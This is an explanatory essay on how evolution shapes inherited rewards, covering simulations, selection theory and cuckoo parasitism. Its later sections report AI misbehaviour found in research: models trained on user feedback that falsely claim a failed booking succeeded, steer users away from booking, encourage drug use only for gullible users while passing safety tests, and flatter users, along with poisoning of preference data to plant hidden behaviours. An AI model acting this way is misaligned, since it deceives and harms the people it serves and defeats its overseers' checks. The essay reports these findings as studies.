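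However, the networks' ancestors had practised the same task, so the experiment doesn't show that the networks would learn other tasks faster. The journal eLife judged the evidence incomplete in the assessment it published with the preprint. On a second task, balancing a pole, evolved networks kept the pole up for about 5 steps out of 1,000 and untrained networks for about 7. Midler and Vazquez found that the evolved networks' moves still resembled those of successful networks, but they measured the gain in learning speed only on the first task.

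### Rewards for living with others

The reward that emerges also depends on whose success the outer loop counts. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) tested this in two five-player games. In Cleanup, players earn a point for each apple they collect, but apples stop growing unless someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns no points. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so greedy players soon strip the orchard.

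Each player got the game's points plus an evolved reward that depended on how many points every player had recently earned. When each player had its own reward function, and selection favoured players who earned the most for themselves, the evolved rewards didn't help in Cleanup, where the group's total stayed close to zero, and helped only moderately in Harvest.

The researchers then gave all five players in a game the same reward function and selected reward functions by the group's total. The players cooperated about as well as players given a reward for fairness, which some of the same researchers had designed by hand in earlier work. In Cleanup, players only needed to find other players' success rewarding. Harvest seemed to need a more complicated mixture, probably because players must also care about others taking too much.

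Selection on individual success also worked if cooperative players mostly met each other, but that required a reliable public measure of how cooperative each player had been. Even the shared reward functions required perfect knowledge of everyone's points. They were also selected for the group's success rather than the individual's. The result therefore shows which rewards serve a group under such selection, but not what would select for group success in nature.

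Abrantes and colleagues defined the reward directly in terms of fitness instead of searching for one. At every step, they added up the share of genes an agent had in common with each living agent, including itself, and gave it the total as its reward. If the only others alive were one with identical genes and one that shared half of them, the agent received 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. When an agent died, it received a final reward for all the copies of its genes that would exist afterwards, with later copies counting less.

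In the simpler of the two simulated worlds, where relatives were exact genetic copies, agents developed several behaviours that nobody had written a reward for. They first learned to attack everyone they met. As they became better at finding food, they had more offspring and met relatives more often, so violence within families peaked. They then learned to spare their kin. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed their stored food to the family.

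This is the best evidence in the simulations that one general signal can produce several of the specialised behaviours that animals show. But the agents could sense exactly how closely related a neighbour was and how large their family was, and the evolutionary algorithm they outperformed was not designed for worlds in which the other agents keep changing. A reward aligned with fitness can also be slow to learn from. Although Abrantes and colleagues could reward fitness directly, they used a version with more frequent rewards in their longest run and in the world with sexual reproduction.

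### A whole life for every test

Abrantes and colleagues wanted to avoid the outer loop because it takes so much computation. To evaluate a reward function, a researcher has to let an agent learn from it for a whole life and then measure the agent's fitness. Luck affects each life, so the researcher has to repeat this many times. The boxes experiment used a grid of only 36 squares, but testing each of 54,000 reward functions in 200 lives of 10,000 steps took 108 billion steps, and Singh and colleagues repeated the tests with different learning rates.

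A more efficient search such as Niekum's needs fewer candidates, but it still has to simulate full lives to test each one. Wang and colleagues saved time in the apple games by letting players keep what they had learned when their reward function changed. They still waited for 4 million steps of play before the first selection, so that the scores would be accurate enough to use. Letting players keep their learning also means that the method tests how well a reward suits experienced players, whereas an animal's inherited reward has to work from birth.

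Ending the agents' lives early also saves time, but it can hide which reward functions are better. In the experiment where the boxes stayed empty for the first half of life, stopping every agent after 10,000 steps would have given all 54,000 reward functions a score of zero.

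## How much can selection write into an inherited reward, and how fast does mutation erode it?

Natural selection has the same difficulty as the researchers in these simulations, because it can test a reward function only through the lives of animals that inherit it. It tests many variants at once, but luck strongly affects the results. Suppose a mutation improves a forager's taste in food enough to give her 1 per cent more children on average. Even in a large population, the mutation has only about a 2 per cent chance of spreading to everyone. Otherwise it dies out, usually because its few early carriers happen to drown or fall ill.

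The feedback is also crude, because the number of children a forager raises depends on everything she did and doesn't show which meals were mistakes. In *Evolvability*, Valiant (2009) treats natural selection as a learning algorithm whose only feedback is such totals, and asks which rules it could find in a realistic time.

### Rules that selection can and cannot find

In Valiant's model, an organism meets situations that differ in n yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a fruit is red or soft. An ideal rule f gives the best response to each situation x, and the organism inherits some other rule r. Both rules answer either +1 or −1. The performance of r is

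Perf(r) = Σ f(x) r(x) D(x)

where D(x) is how often situation x occurs. This equals the share of situations in which r is right minus the share in which it is wrong, so a perfect rule scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0 on average.

In each generation, mutation produces a limited number of variants of the current rule, and organisms try each variant on a sample of situations. If any variants beat the current rule by more than a set margin, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, the next rule is one that did about as well as the current one.

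A class of ideal rules is evolvable if this process, starting anywhere, can reliably get within any chosen error ε of any rule in the class. The number of variants, experiences and generations it needs must grow no faster than a polynomial in n and 1/ε. With 50 conditions, n² is a feasible 2,500, but 2ⁿ is about a million billion, which is too many.

Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that the evolvable classes are exactly those that an algorithm can learn from only a measure of how well its guesses correlate with the right answers. Such an algorithm receives only an overall score and can't examine the individual examples it got wrong.

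Selection can learn some useful rules this way. Suppose a fruit is good to eat when it is both red and soft, and that each cue is present half the time, independently of the others. A population starts with a rule that accepts all large fruit, which scores 0. A mutation that also requires the fruit to be red raises the score to 0.5, and another that requires it to be soft raises the score to 0.75. Dropping the size requirement then gives a perfect score of 1. Valiant proves that when all combinations of cues are equally common, selection can find any rule that requires every cue on some list to be present.

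Selection can't find parity rules, which depend on whether the number of relevant cues present is odd or even. If the relevant cues were red and soft, a fruit with exactly one of them would be good and a fruit with both or neither would be bad. A rule that approves of red fruit would then be right exactly half the time. Any other guess that leaves out a relevant cue or includes an irrelevant one likewise scores 0. With 20 cues there are about a million possible lists of relevant cues, and all but one score the same, so selection has no improvement to follow. Representing the rules differently doesn't help. But a learner that could examine individual fruits could work out the list from a few dozen examples with simple algebra.

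These proofs are limited evidence about real animals. "Polynomial" can still mean slow. The number of experiences required in Valiant's proof is proportional to (n/ε)⁶, which is a trillion for ten cues and an ε of 0.1, although selection may need far fewer in practice. The results also depend on the assumption about how often cues occur. Feldman later proved that selection can't find Valiant's red-and-soft rules under every possible pattern of frequencies.

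Valiant suggests that complex mechanisms evolve in stages. Once a simple rule exists, later rules can use its output as one of their cues, and any amount of complexity can build up as long as each stage is beneficial by itself. He adds that this would make organisms modular. If he is right, we should expect inherited rewards to be a collection of small rules that were each beneficial when they appeared. A rule for inclusive fitness would have to be reachable through such stages, and nobody has shown whether it is.

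### How many bits per generation?

Even when every step is beneficial, selection can make only limited progress in each generation. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky measures this limit in bits. If two parents have 16 children and the population is stable, two of the children reproduce on average. Selection has narrowed 16 children to 2, a factor of eight, or 3 bits. He treats this as the most information a generation could add.

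The same selection also has to remove harmful mutations. A mutation that reduces its carriers' number of children by 1 per cent lasts about 100 generations on average, so in total it reduces reproduction about as much as a mutation that kills its first carrier. Yudkowsky concludes that preserving an unimportant gene takes as much selection as preserving an important one. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution* therefore estimates that in mammals, with an error rate of 10⁻⁸ per DNA base per generation, selection could preserve at most about 10⁸ meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes at 2 bits per base.

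The physicist David MacKay had already argued that sex makes selection much faster. In his model, a genome has G positions, each right or wrong, and its fitness is the number of right positions. The fitter half of the population survives each generation. With mutation alone, the population gains at most about 1 bit per generation. With recombination, which shuffles the parents' genes, it gains on the order of √G bits. If G is 10,000 and half the positions are right at the start, a sexual population gets nearly all of them right in roughly 250 generations, while one that relies on mutation needs at least several thousand.

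Recombination helps because it brings together improvements that arose in different families, but it can also separate genes that depend on each other. For example, a gene that makes people generous to a brother may be useless or harmful without another that helps them recognise him. MacKay leaves this out because he assumes that each correct position adds the same amount of fitness regardless of the others. He also assumes that selection picks exactly the better half, so nobody with good genes dies by accident.

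*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) gives the most general result. The paper measures information by how far selection changes the probabilities of evolutionary outcomes. If a gene has two forms that would be equally likely without selection, selection adds 1 bit by making one form certain, but only about 0.08 bits by making it two-thirds likely.

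They prove that a population gains at most kNC bits in one generation. N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. C measures how much fitness varies:

C = Σ x w log₂ w

Here x is the share of the population with a given genotype and w is that genotype's relative fitness. For the two equally common designs with relative fitnesses of 1.1 and 0.9, C is about 0.007 bits. In a population of 10,000, the limit is therefore about 72 bits per generation without sexual reproduction and 144 with it.

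This exceeds Yudkowsky's 3 bits because reproduction involves choosing thousands of parents, and selection slightly biases every choice. The biases add up most efficiently when selection on each gene is weak. At the other extreme, if only the carriers of one new mutation could reproduce, the mutation would take over at once, but the population would gain only 1 bit per unit of C.

Hledík and colleagues calculate that selection could in theory accumulate information equal to a tenth of the human genome in about a million generations. They assume an effective population of 10,000 and a C of 0.03, which gives 600 bits per generation. They think it is unlikely to have happened this fast, since some selection was probably strong and some probably reversed earlier gains.

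The following results on how much information selection can maintain against mutation cover simple cases and are not a general proof. With a mutation rate of μ, strong selection on a gene maintains about 0.69/μ bits per unit of C, while weak selection can maintain up to N/(μ(1 + 4Nμ)). If μ is 10⁻⁸ and N is 10,000, these are about 70 million and a trillion bits. The second figure is far more than the human genome could hold, so something else must be the limit.

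In one of their simulations, 40 individuals had 1,000 genes each, with free recombination and a 1 per cent advantage for the better form of each gene. Selection kept each gene in its better form only about two-thirds of the time, but together the genes held 88 bits of information about the trait they influenced. C was only 0.0012. The strength of a liking for sugar could be such a trait, with information spread thinly over many genes.

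So the total amount of information probably isn't what prevents animals from inheriting a reward for fitness. About 6 bits would be enough to specify the weight on a brother's welfare to within 1 or 2 per cent of the range from zero to one. Even Yudkowsky's estimate of 25 megabytes would leave room for very many such weights, although genes also have to build the circuits that use them.

### The error threshold

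In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen showed that copying errors can limit the length of a genome. Suppose one best sequence has L sites and leaves s times as many copies as any other sequence. Each site has a probability u of changing when the sequence copies itself, so the probability of a perfect copy is

Q = (1 − u)^L ≈ e^(−uL)

If the best sequence makes up a share x of a large asexual population, and we ignore the rare mutations that restore it, its share in the next generation is

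x′ = sQx / (sx + 1 − x)

When x is small, the denominator is close to 1, so the share grows only if sQ is greater than 1. That requires e^(−uL) > 1/s, or

L < ln(s)/u

If s is 2 and u is 0.001, the limit is about 690 sites. With 500 sites, the best sequence settles at about 21 per cent of the population. With 800 sites, its share falls by about 10 per cent per generation when it is rare, and it disappears even though it still reproduces twice as fast as everything else. The limit depends on the logarithm of the advantage s, so raising s from 2 to 1,000 makes the limit only ten times longer.

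This model can include error repair as a lower u. At the mammalian rate of 10⁻⁸, an s of 2 allows about 69 million sites. But one estimate that Hledík and colleagues cite puts 8.2 per cent of the human genome, or about 250 million sites, under selective constraint, and the genome has not degenerated into a random sequence.

Two of Eigen's assumptions explain the difference. His model has no recombination, but two human parents who carry different errors can have a child with neither. It also treats every imperfect sequence as equally bad, although most human mutations do little harm. When the mutation rate is above the threshold, a population loses its one perfect sequence but may still have many that work almost as well. The model fits simple asexual replicators best and is a poor guide to how complicated a human drive can be.

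Suppose a drive depends on 1,000 DNA sites, and a mutation at any of them breaks it. At a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸ per site per generation, about one newborn in 100,000 would carry a new mutation that breaks the drive. If selection stopped, half the population would still have an intact drive after about 69,000 generations, or 1.7 million years.

If people with a broken drive have 1 per cent fewer children, the broken version settles at about one person in 1,000, where new breaks balance those that selection removes. If the working version's advantage were smaller than one in 100,000, selection could not keep up with mutation. In a population of 10,000, chance sets a stricter limit, because luck largely determines the fate of any variant with an advantage below about one in 10,000. A reward's advantage can fall below that level even though the reward still matters in principle, as in Ackley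 and Littman's simulated world, where a good instinct shielded it from selection.

### One evaluator or several drives

If all of an animal's motivation came from one general fitness signal, a mutation that broke the signal could leave the animal with no reason to eat, drink or mate. An animal with separate drives would still get hungry if it lost its interest in sweetness. This seems to be a good reason for natural selection to favour separate drives.

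Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) make a related argument, about behaviour rather than mutation, in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*. They argue that goals such as feeding, drinking and mating track fitness better in balance than when one dominates, as in addiction. Each goal is an imperfect proxy for fitness, and proxy failure happens when an agent pursues a proxy so hard that it misses the target. The paper describes separate circuits for these goals in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, and another region, the striatum, that settles conflicts between them.

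The argument is plausible for conflicts between drives. If a forager's love of honey is too strong, fear may still stop her from climbing a dangerous tree. But several drives can fail together if a drug or a new environment affects them all, and the balance between them can be wrong. The commentary doesn't measure how much having diverse drives protects an animal.

The argument about mutation is weaker than it appears, because separate drives give mutation more targets. Suppose a single evaluator needs 1,000 sites, and an animal whose evaluator is broken leaves no offspring. Ten separate drives need 300 sites each because they can't share all their machinery, and losing one drive reduces the animal's offspring by a tenth. At the same mutation rate, mutation and selection balance as follows.

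| | One evaluator | Ten drives |
|---|---|---|
| New breaks per 100,000 births | 1 | 3 |
| Loss of offspring from one break | 100% | 10% |
| Animals with a break, per 100,000 | 1 | 30 |
| Average loss of offspring in the population | 0.001% | 0.003% |

An animal that inherits a broken drive is much better off with ten drives than with one, but the population is slightly worse off. Milder damage stays in the population longer, so the average loss depends only on how often breaks occur. Animals also depend on a single heart, and mutation hasn't eliminated hearts, because selection quickly removes animals with defective ones.

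Selection also does not protect a backup drive that does exactly the same job as another. Losing one of the two does not reduce fitness, so mutation can destroy it. Overlapping drives can last only if each contributes something of its own. For example, hunger and a taste for sugar both lead an animal to eat, but only hunger signals that it has gone too long without food.

A better reason to expect separate drives is probably that they are easier to change. If food becomes scarce, selection can strengthen hunger without altering the fear of snakes, whereas a change to a single evaluator might disturb every choice the animal makes. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues discuss a theory that sexual reproduction favours genes that work independently in this way. Recombination keeps combining a gene with different genes, so one that works only with a particular partner will often fail. A drive that is useful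 whatever the animal's other drives are would do better.

### Can genes refer to a learned concept?

Even if the genome had plenty of room for a reward for fitness, and every step towards it was beneficial, the genome would still need some way to connect the reward to fitness. A person can learn the concept of inclusive fitness from a book, so we might imagine a gene that makes thoughts of higher inclusive fitness pleasant.

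Alex Turner, a researcher in AI alignment, has argued that genes can't do this directly. When a person learns a concept, her brain stores it in a pattern of connections that depends on her experience, and another person may store the same concept differently. A gene would have to specify which pattern would come to mean "fitness" before the person learns anything. The same difficulty arises with the spider that an animal knows is behind it but can't see. A gene can specify a circuit that responds to sweetness, because the nerves from the tongue follow much the same course in everyone.

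Turner applies the argument to human values generally. If genes can't attach a reward directly to the concept of death or family, then people's concern about these must come from simpler inherited rewards and from learning.

One reply is that flexible learning evolved in animals that already had circuits for regulating energy, temperature and mating. Those circuits existed long before complex brains, and the new learning could connect to them through signals from inside the body. Hunger doesn't have to be wired to a forager's concept of food, because she learns which things relieve it. This resembles Valiant's account, in which new rules use the outputs of old ones.

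The reply shows that genes can influence learned concepts without locating them in advance. In imprinting, for example, a gosling inherits a tendency to follow a conspicuous moving thing that it sees soon after hatching, and it learns what that thing looks like. Its genes don't encode its mother's appearance, so it may follow a person if it sees one first. The inherited tendency picks out the mother by how the gosling meets her, and a similar tendency could pick out a forager's brother by the fact that they grew up together.

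Such a method needs an event or a bodily signal that usually picks out the right thing. Hunger does this for food, and early contact does it for close relatives. No signal in a forager's body rises when one of her brother's children survives in another valley and falls by twice as much when her own child dies. She might feel joy at the survival and grief at the death, but those feelings would come from her attachments to particular people, and they would be the same if the children were all adopted.

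## How can others exploit what a learner finds rewarding?

A reed warbler's genes can't encode a description of its future chicks, so the bird follows a simpler rule and feeds whatever begs in its nest. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) describes how the common cuckoo exploits this rule. The female cuckoo removes one warbler egg and lays her own in its place, all in less than ten seconds. Her chick hatches first and, while still blind, pushes the other eggs out. The warblers then feed it for about five weeks, even when it weighs six times as much as they do.

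Whoever controls a cue that a learner treats as reward can steer what the learner does and learns, and gains more by doing so the more the learner relies on that cue. Suppose the reward a warbler gets from feeding a nest depends partly on how much begging it hears, with weight w, and partly on other evidence, with weight 1 − w. A chick that fakes 10 extra units of begging raises the reward by 9 units if w is 0.9 but by only 2 if w is 0.2. If faking harms the chick as much as a 5-unit rise in the warbler's reward helps it, the chick benefits only when w is above 0.5.

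### Fakes that beat the real thing

In the mid-twentieth century, the biologist Niko Tinbergen and others found that animals sometimes prefer an exaggerated fake, called a supernormal stimulus, to the real thing. *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant* describes classic experiments in which herring gull chicks responded more strongly to a false bill with an enhanced red spot than to a realistic one, and adult birds preferred to sit on a gigantic cube-shaped fake egg. Selection presumably never corrected the adults' preference because gulls don't lay cube-shaped eggs. Davies notes that gulls also prefer eggs slightly larger and more finely speckled than their own, and that cuckoo eggs tend to differ from their hosts' eggs in the same two ways.

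Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998), in *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls*, investigated how one cuckoo chick gets as much food as a whole brood of warblers. When they put a single blackbird or song thrush chick as heavy as a cuckoo in a warbler nest, the warblers brought it less food than they would bring a cuckoo, so size alone doesn't explain it. When a loudspeaker also played the begging calls of a cuckoo or a warbler brood, the warblers fed the chick as much as they would feed a cuckoo. A lone warbler chick calls about once every three seconds, a brood nearly four times a second and a cuckoo between five and six times a second, so the cuckoo sounds like a brood of hungry chicks.

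Exaggerating a begging signal does not always get a nestling more food. In *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo*, Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999) tested whether the cuckoo's bright red mouth is a supernormal stimulus. They reddened the mouths of ordinary nestlings and found that robins, dunnocks and reed warblers gave these nestlings no extra food. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, Tian, Han and colleagues played cuckoo calls to barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts, and the swallows made fewer feeding visits.

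An exploiter therefore has to match what its victim responds to, and some can learn how. Newly hatched Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos call like the chicks of fairy-wrens, their usual hosts. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* reports that when researchers moved young cuckoos to thornbill nests, the cuckoos gradually changed their calls until they sounded very much like thornbill chicks.

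Courting males also exploit existing responses, a tactic biologists call a sensory trap. Female cockroaches are especially keen on sugar while their eggs are developing, and *Nutritional condition affects tergal gland secretion and courtship success of male cockroaches* describes how males offer them a sugary secretion. In about 1,500 species of cichlid fish, males have spots on a fin that look like eggs. In *A Sensory Bias Has Triggered the Evolution of Egg-Spots in Cichlid Fishes*, Egger, Klaefiger and colleagues (2011) showed animated pictures of males to females of a species whose males lack these spots. The females preferred the pictures with added spots, which suggests the preference existed before any male exploited it.

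Victims can evolve to rely less on a cue that others fake. Male splitfin fish have a yellow tail band that resembles an insect larva, and females find less real food when the bands distract them. *Sensory trap leads to reliable communication without a shift in nonsexual responses* reports that females therefore evolved to respond only to a stronger stimulus.

Most of these animals are responding to a false cue and may not be learning from it. But a warbler has to learn what its own eggs look like, and if its first clutch contains a cuckoo egg, it will learn to accept eggs of that kind too. Learning to recognise chicks would be even riskier, because a warbler whose first brood was a lone cuckoo would later reject its own young. Davies cites an analysis by the biologist Arnon Lotem in which accepting any chick does better than learning from the first brood. This may explain why birds that inspect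 their eggs carefully will feed a chick that looks nothing like them.

### Can offspring trust their parents?

In *Parent-Offspring Conflict* (1974), the biologist Robert Trivers argued that a learner's own parents have reasons to exploit it. Parents and offspring can disagree about how to divide resources and how much the offspring should help its siblings. Suppose giving an infant another month of milk reduces its mother's success with her next child by 2 units. She is equally related to both children, so she gains by stopping when the month is worth less than 2 units to the infant. If the next child will be a full sibling, that child's loss counts half as much toward the infant's inclusive fitness, so the infant gains by continuing until the month is worth less than 1 unit. When the month is worth between 1 and 2 units, each can gain by manipulating the other.

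Parents control much of what a child finds rewarding, including food, comfort and praise. Trivers therefore concluded, as Cosmides and Tooby later did, that offspring can't rely on their parents for disinterested guidance. He expected children to resist that guidance only where their interests conflict with their parents'. A mother has no reason to mislead her child about which snakes are dangerous, but she has a reason to overstate how much the child should share with its siblings. The argument doesn't measure how suspicious children actually are.

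Offspring can manipulate their parents too, but ordinary chicks don't call as fast as cuckoo chicks. One likely reason is that a chick in a brood of four that called faster would make all the extra effort but get only about a quarter of the extra food.

### The cost of being suspicious

Reed warblers often reject eggs that look unlike their own. This behaviour probably evolved in response to cuckoos, since birds that cuckoos can't use as hosts, such as those that nest in holes, rarely reject strange eggs. Cuckoos have in turn evolved eggs that resemble those of hosts that reject bad matches.

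When a cuckoo's egg closely matches a warbler's, the warbler can mistakenly keep the cuckoo's egg or throw out one of its own. Davies calculates that, with an average clutch of four, a warbler that accepts every egg keeps all four of its own if no cuckoo has visited and loses them all if one has.

A warbler that tries to reject a well-matched cuckoo egg makes an error 30 per cent of the time and loses all its own eggs. Otherwise it keeps an average of 2.5 of its 4 eggs, because the cuckoo took one and the warbler breaks an average of half an egg while removing the cuckoo's. Its overall average is therefore 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 eggs. If there is no cuckoo egg, Davies assumes that the warbler still makes an error 30 per cent of the time, which costs it 1.2 of its own eggs each time. It then keeps an average of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2.8 = 3.64 eggs.

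If cuckoos visit a share p of nests, rejecting is better when

1.75p + 3.64(1 − p) > 4(1 − p)

This requires p to be above about 17 per cent. Davies gets 19 per cent because he rounds 3.64 down to 3.6.

| Share of nests with a cuckoo egg | Own eggs left if the warbler accepts all | Own eggs left if it tries to reject |
|---|---|---|
| 6% (Britain as a whole) | 3.76 | 3.53 |
| 9% (fenland sites, 1986) | 3.64 | 3.47 |
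| 22% (fenland sites, 1985) | 3.12 | 3.22 |

At most of these rates, a warbler does better to accept the occasional cuckoo egg. The fenland birds rejected only 3 per cent of well-matched model eggs, but 56 per cent when the researchers also put a stuffed cuckoo on the nest. At one of these sites, cuckoos laid in 22 per cent of nests in 1985 and only 2 to 6 per cent a decade later. Over the same period, the warblers' rejection of badly matched models fell from 75 to 25 per cent, a drop Davies considers too fast for genetic change.

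When cuckoos are very rare, trying to reject their eggs can do a warbler more harm than good, even if it seldom makes mistakes. Lindholm (1999), in *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism*, uses a similar model in which the warbler loses one egg with each false alarm. If cuckoos use 1 per cent of nests, trying to reject their eggs is worthwhile only if the warbler makes a false alarm in fewer than about 1 in 190 of the other nests. At a Welsh lake where cuckoos did not parasitise the warblers, she saw birds peck hard at a solid model egg, sometimes up to 100 times in half an hour. Many of the birds that pecked still kept the egg, and seem to have recognised it but made little effort to get rid of it.

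A host may also lack defences because it hasn't had time to evolve them. Dunnocks accept brown speckled cuckoo eggs among their own plain turquoise ones. In North America, where cowbirds also lay in other birds' nests, species long exposed to cowbirds reject more cowbird eggs than species exposed only recently.

### False ratings in training data

Developers often train language models on people's judgements, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how people would score an answer, and its scores become the language model's reward. Anyone who supplies comparisons therefore controls a small part of that reward.

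Random errors have to be common before they do much damage. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly swapped the better and worse labels in HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons. Swapping 16.3 per cent of the labels halved the average gap between a small reward model's scores for better and worse answers, while a larger model required 32.6 per cent. Much of this damage did not show up in the usual accuracy measure. With 50 per cent swapped, the labels contained no information, but the reward model still produced orderly-looking scores, which tended to follow the length of the answer.

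Real comparisons already contain many errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that about 39 per cent of the labels in HH-RLHF are noise. This estimate is uncertain because many comparisons are matters of taste with no correct answer.

Deliberate errors can have an effect at much lower rates. *SAFER* (2025) reviews experiments in which corrupting 0.5 per cent of the preference data gave a model a hidden harmful behaviour, and others in which changing 0.3 per cent of the labels was enough to manipulate one. These figures aren't directly comparable with 16.3 per cent, because they concern particular behaviours, whereas the swaps weakened the reward model as a whole. But the difference makes sense, because random errors partly cancel out while deliberate ones all push the model in the same direction. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate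 Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a benchmark study in which corrupting slightly more of the data could change a model's outputs disproportionately.

The amount needed also depends on what the attacker can do. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who can only add comparisons may need many of them, and other work in which changing a small share of existing labels was enough.

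Developers can filter out suspicious ratings, but they will miss some false ones and discard some honest ones, just as warblers accept some cuckoo eggs and reject some of their own. Suppose 100 of 10,000 ratings are false, and a filter removes 90 per cent of the false ones and 5 per cent of the honest ones. It discards 90 false ratings and 495 honest ones. The filter may still be worth using, since losing a few hundred ratings harms a reward model less than losing an egg harms a warbler. But if the filter looks for unusual ratings, many of those it removes will come from people with unusual views, and the reward model will become worse at predicting what those people want.

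### Learners that influence their raters

A language model that gets its reward from people can also exploit them. Like a cuckoo chick, it can get more by influencing those who reward it, without having to alter its own reward signal.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, a user asked for a booking and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when told about it. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users described harmful desires, such as a temptation to take drugs, and gave good ratings for encouragement. The model learned to encourage them despite its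 earlier safety training.

Not all real users would reward such answers, so the researchers repeated the experiment on drugs and similar temptations with a group in which only 2 per cent of users would. The model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else sensible advice. It could tell them apart by clues in their descriptions, such as signs of gullibility, though the effect didn't depend on those particular clues. On standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery), the retrained model scored no differently from the original model.

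The researchers' defences worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful encouragement but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Filtering out conversations that another language model judged harmful often helped, but no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to notice. Similarly, warblers that reject only poorly matched eggs give an advantage to cuckoos whose eggs match better.

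No real people took part in that experiment, but later work shows that real people also reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50 per cent more than other people did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

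How much sycophancy comes from training on people's ratings is less clear. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one study found sycophancy in models before any such training, but that the result did not replicate on OpenAI's models. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that, in three sets of preference data, the answers people preferred were slightly more validating on average. Ties were common, though, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

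A slight preference in human feedback can produce a strong tendency in the model. Suppose people choose an agreeing answer over an equally good disagreeing one 55 per cent of the time. A standard reward model would represent this as a difference in reward of ln(55/45), or about 0.2. In a common form of RLHF, the best policy multiplies the original odds of agreeing by e^(0.2/β), where β is the strength of a penalty for departing from the original model. If β is 0.1 and the original model agreed half the time, the odds become about 7.4 to 1, so the trained model agrees 88 per cent of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formally describes how training amplifies such a bias.

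Some defences give the model less information about what people want to hear. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites a study in which rewording users' statements as questions reduced sycophancy more than explicit instructions did. The rewording may also remove context that a helpful answer needs. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to exploit than users for a similar reason. The model usually has no information about the particular rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

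## When does an agent manipulate its own reward?

A cuckoo chick gets food from reed warblers by faking a cue that they find rewarding. A warbler that could stimulate its own reward circuits could get the same reward without feeding any chick. This form of reward tampering is called wireheading.

In 1954, the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner gave rats a way to manipulate their own reward by implanting electrodes in their brains and letting them press a lever for a brief electric current. Rats with electrodes in certain regions pressed the lever again and again. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues write in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that the rats became addicted and forgot to eat and sleep, but the evidence that rats neglect food comes mainly from later experiments. In one, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave hungry rats an hour a day in which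 they could press one lever for food and another for stimulation. Some rats, depending on where their electrodes were, spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they starved. The short session forced the rats to trade food off against stimulation, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have done if both levers had been available all day.

Cocaine also acts directly on the brain's reward circuits, but rats don't always prefer it to a pleasant taste. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (2007), Lenoir and colleagues offered rats a choice between water sweetened with saccharin and an intravenous dose of cocaine, and 94 per cent preferred saccharin. Larger doses of cocaine did not reverse the preference, and rats whose cocaine use had already escalated also preferred saccharin.

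Saccharin is itself a false reward, since it tastes sweet but provides no energy, but the rats made the same choice with sucrose, a real sugar. The study shows that direct access to the reward circuits is not always enough to make an animal give up everything else. It doesn't show that a rat with nothing sweet to drink would leave cocaine alone, and it is only weak evidence about electrical stimulation, which takes effect faster than a drug.

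### Why pain is hard to switch off

A reward that an animal can turn up at will is a poor guide to what it should do, and so is a warning that it can turn off. Gwern discusses such signals in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay about slow outer processes that correct fast inner ones. A company can judge its departments by any measure it chooses, such as daily users. If the measure is misleading, the company may eventually go bankrupt. Bankruptcy provides only one bit of information about millions of decisions, but managers can't avoid it forever by choosing a more flattering measure.

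DeepMind used a similar arrangement to train 30 agents to play capture the flag in a video game. Each agent learned from internal rewards for events such as capturing a flag, which happened often enough for fast learning. An outer process replaced agents that did badly in matches with mutated copies of better agents and their internal rewards. An agent that learned to collect internal rewards while its team lost would therefore soon be replaced.

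Natural selection checks animals in this way, but a rat that starves at the lever can't learn from it. Gwern suggests that pain provides a check within an animal's lifetime, because it forces the animal to account for the condition of its body when it plans, even if it predicts that it will be fine.

Pain combines a sensation with a motive to make it stop, and a person can have the sensation without the motive. Some patients who receive morphine after pain has begun say that the pain is as intense as before but that they no longer mind it. People who lose the sensation too, through leprosy or diabetes, can injure themselves badly without noticing.

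The surgeon Paul Brand tried to give such patients an artificial substitute: gloves and socks that measured pressure and heat. The patients ignored the warnings when it was inconvenient to stop. When Brand's team added electric shocks, patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing and switched it back on. Gwern takes this account from Brand's memoir, *The Gift of Pain*, which is reasonable evidence that patients did this but doesn't show how often.

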